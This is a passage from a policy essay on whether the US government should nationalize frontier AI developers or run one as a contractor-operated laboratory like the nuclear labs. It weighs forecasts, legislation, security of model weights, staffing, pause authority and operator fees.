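Others want public ownership because they consider AI too dangerous for private companies. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. The entrepreneur Charles Jennings, in *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, reprinted by Portside, calls for federal ownership modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission. Tanglao (2024), in *p0925 to whom does the world belong*, quotes a description of the government's role under that commission as "owner, not operator," so Jennings comes closest to proposing a contractor-operated laboratory. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, instead concerns who owns the companies' shares, and a shareholding does not require a laboratory or an operator.

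### Lighter control and the nuclear warning

Most forecasts of government involvement predict something less than a national laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a more systematic estimate from a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They considered the first AI system that would speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model.

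| How the government might lead the project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalizing a company partway through | 4% |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% |
| Any government-led project | 34% |

The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. They expected officials to prefer the less coercive arrangements because those would attract more private-sector talent.

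*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues for a public-private partnership. A full takeover would be expensive and open to legal challenge, and the government has little recent experience running such projects. It would also need the companies' willing help, which they are more likely to give if they can still profit.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual path to nationalization. The government would first demand information about models, then set conditions on their release, then bring the companies into classified work. It would consider a takeover only after those steps failed or a crisis struck. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Soon afterward, the government temporarily restricted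 access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards. The dispute showed that nobody had clear authority to decide whether a company could release a model. Congress could assign that authority without nationalizing any company.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and propose ways to control superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." Developers would have to give the department a model's weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

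Opponents of government control draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history. James Erwin of the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform called the Atomic Energy Commission a "cautionary tale" in The Hill. According to a summary by OODA Loop, he argued that electricity could have become almost free if the commission had not put weapons first. His price claim is hard to believe, because private owners have since built reactors, such as those at Vogtle, at enormous cost.

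Congress also ended the commission's monopoly on reactors after eight years, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies develop nuclear power under federal regulation. The National Interest (2025) credits the act with helping the United States lead in the technology. Both accounts are about how much of an industry the government should control, and neither shows that contractors run laboratories poorly.

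R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Thierer, objects more generally that government ownership of AI companies would require officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer thinks competition makes those choices better. The objection applies even to a well-run laboratory, because one laboratory can pursue fewer ideas than an industry.

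### The argument for a contractor-operated laboratory

The case for the contractor-operated form rests on four premises:

- The government should decide what the most capable AI is for.
- The people who can build it will not work under civil service rules.
- A laboratory under government control would protect the technology better than a company does.
- Public ownership would direct more of the benefits to the public.

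If all four are true, it seems to follow that the government should own the laboratory and hire a contractor to run it.

The government could legally direct an AI laboratory as it directs the nuclear laboratories, but this would work less well in practice. At a weapons laboratory, the government is the main customer and has known for decades what it wants. The sponsor of an AI laboratory would have to change its plans much more often, and appropriations law makes such changes slow. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of a fiscal year, so that a late budget would not freeze the project. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day. Their doubts support using a contractor, but they also imply that the sponsor would struggle to judge the contractor's decisions.

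A contractor could keep its staff outside the civil service and its pay limits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. But pay is only part of the hiring problem. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) called for the government to own and run some AI infrastructure itself. Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that the paper treated hiring as a matter of money, when experts also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Lockwood also warned that absorbing the laboratories' contractors into the government would make them less agile.

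The federation thinks an FFRDC could attract researchers by letting them publish and choose important problems, since some have left industry for much lower university salaries. This is plausible for a center that tests models, but a secret laboratory racing China could offer little freedom to publish or choose problems.

The security premise has prominent support. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that the Energy Department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for almost 80 years and that doing so is part of their contractors' culture. Daniel Poneman was the department's deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014, when the break-in at Y-12 occurred. Harris and Harris think the companies' security is so poor that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones. They rely heavily on anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot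 check how accurate this is.

A model's weights are harder to guard than plutonium. A trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. As with the classified files at Los Alamos, someone could copy the weights without removing the original. Researchers also carry ideas about training in their heads. Keeping the model on a classified network would help, but ordinary customers could not use it there. To sell access, the laboratory would need copies on many servers connected to the internet.

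Tighter security would also make it harder to keep staff. Harris and Harris say that a large share of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many of them could not get clearances. The government does not need to own a company to improve its security. Harris and Harris recommend several measures that could start without a national project, and federal counterintelligence officers could help a private company.

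The public benefit premise depends on which benefit the government wants. Schneier and Sanders want open models responsive to the public, while the US-China Commission wanted an advantage over a rival country. These goals conflict because a laboratory cannot publish its best model and also keep it from China. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) warns that secret development would concentrate power and make people distrust AI. It recommends following the Apollo program instead, with public research, civilian uses and help for small businesses. The existing science laboratories, unlike the weapons laboratories, are a good precedent for that kind of openness.

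Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if ownership achieves something that regulation and contracts cannot. The strongest candidate is control over whether development continues. A private developer that pauses for safety loses ground to its rivals and still has to pay its investors and suppliers, while a laboratory on cost reimbursement would recover its costs.

### A hypothetical conversion

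Suppose Congress decides to turn one leading developer into a contractor-operated laboratory with a budget of $50 billion a year. The government would first have to acquire the company, and the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why their plan waits for a collapse. The president could not simply seize the company, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to take over steel mills during the Korean War. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government direct so much computing power to its own project that private companies could no longer train frontier models, but notes that experts dispute this.

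**Weights and data centers.** The government would own the weights, the training software and any computers that came with the company. The contract would have to say so, because operators of the current laboratories can keep many patent rights. Developers also rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. The government would acquire only the leases on those computers, and would have to keep paying the cloud companies or build its own data centers. Harris and Harris favor a new secure site because Chinese parts in existing data centers could be open to spying or sabotage.

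A separate company could employ the researchers, as at Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This operator would have to replace their company shares with cash.

**Halting a training run.** The sponsor and the laboratory's director should both be able to stop work, as they can at Los Alamos. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and would require a new safety argument before each stage of development. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that requires a pause. A separate team would estimate the risk, so that the people managing it would not be evaluating their own work.

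These rules address a weakness shown by the long-tolerated criticality violations at Los Alamos. But halts would be expensive, because an annual budget of $50 billion comes to about $137 million a day, and most of that spending would continue while the computers sat idle. Since this expense would discourage halts, the operator's fee should not also depend on meeting training deadlines.

The ban on FFRDCs competing with private firms would prevent the laboratory from selling access to its models as a "public option" unless Congress granted an exception or let a separate company sell it. Harris and Harris suggest giving investors a share of the revenue from models that are safe to sell, partly because they doubt the government could pay for the whole project. Some foreign customers might leave even if sales were allowed. R&D World quotes a critic who thinks nobody abroad would trust an AI company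 partly owned by the American government.

**The operator.** Another AI company would know how to run the laboratory but would learn a competitor's secrets, so conflict-of-interest rules would probably exclude it. Universities and nonprofits such as Battelle or MITRE have fewer conflicts but have never trained a frontier model. The most workable choice may be a new nonprofit led by the developer's own managers, provided they sold their shares in other AI companies. But no other eligible bidder would have comparable experience, so the government could not credibly threaten to replace the nonprofit.

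A testing center would be easier to staff and run. Poneman notes that Idaho National Laboratory already helps several competing reactor companies while keeping their designs secret from one another. The Energy Department could do the same for AI companies, providing computers and scientific data they lack. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* adds that the laboratories can produce original data by simulating processes such as nuclear reactions and the aging of materials.

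The fee for running the converted developer would be large in dollars even at the laboratories' usual rates.

| Rate | Where it comes from | Yearly fee on $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70% | Lawrence Berkeley, fiscal 2014 | $350 million |
| 1.76% | Average Energy Department laboratory, fiscal 2014 | $880 million |
| 3.17% | Los Alamos, fiscal 2014 | $1.59 billion |

At the average rate, the fee would be $880 million, roughly four times what the operators of all 16 contractor-run laboratories together could earn in fiscal 2014. If the operator gave all of it to its 500 most valuable researchers, each would get $1.76 million a year on top of the salary the government reimburses. That might keep many of them, but not those whom rivals offer tens of millions. The yearly grade would have less influence, since under the Office of Science's scale the difference between an A- and a B+ for science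 would be about $26 million, or 0.05 percent of the budget.

### The differences that matter most

The large private market for AI matters most because it makes the other problems worse. Only the government buys nuclear warheads, so Los Alamos does not have to match a private competitor's product or pay. AI companies earn money from customers and learn from how people use their models. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes how this helps the leading companies stay ahead. Usage provides training data and revenue, revenue attracts investors, and better models help the staff build the next ones. A laboratory without commercial customers would need Congress to replace that revenue and would still lose much of the data.

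AI models also go out of date much faster than weapons. jhallard estimates that a model the government obtains could fall behind the best private ones within three months. The Federation of American Scientists expects that just setting up a new FFRDC would take about 18 months. Poneman similarly points out that the Energy Department has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD plan new AI chips every year. The government would therefore mainly be buying a team's ability to produce the next model.

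That team could leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements, whereas plutonium specialists have few other places to work. According to jhallard, many leading researchers are already rich and care about the mission and their colleagues. jhallard imagines a dispute between the government and Anthropic in which a few senior researchers resign, projects slow down, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. That scenario is a hostile takeover, and researchers might react differently if the company had failed or they supported the change. JPL's loss of engineers to space companies suggests that the risk is real even at a respected laboratory.

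The government could remove some of these pressures by banning private frontier training. Researchers would then have fewer other employers to choose from in the United States, and customers would have fewer alternatives. But the laboratory would become the kind of monopoly that critics of the Atomic Energy Commission fear, and the ban would not stop developers abroad. Schneier and Sanders say Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind the leading American ones, so a laboratory that lost a year to reorganization could start out behind them.
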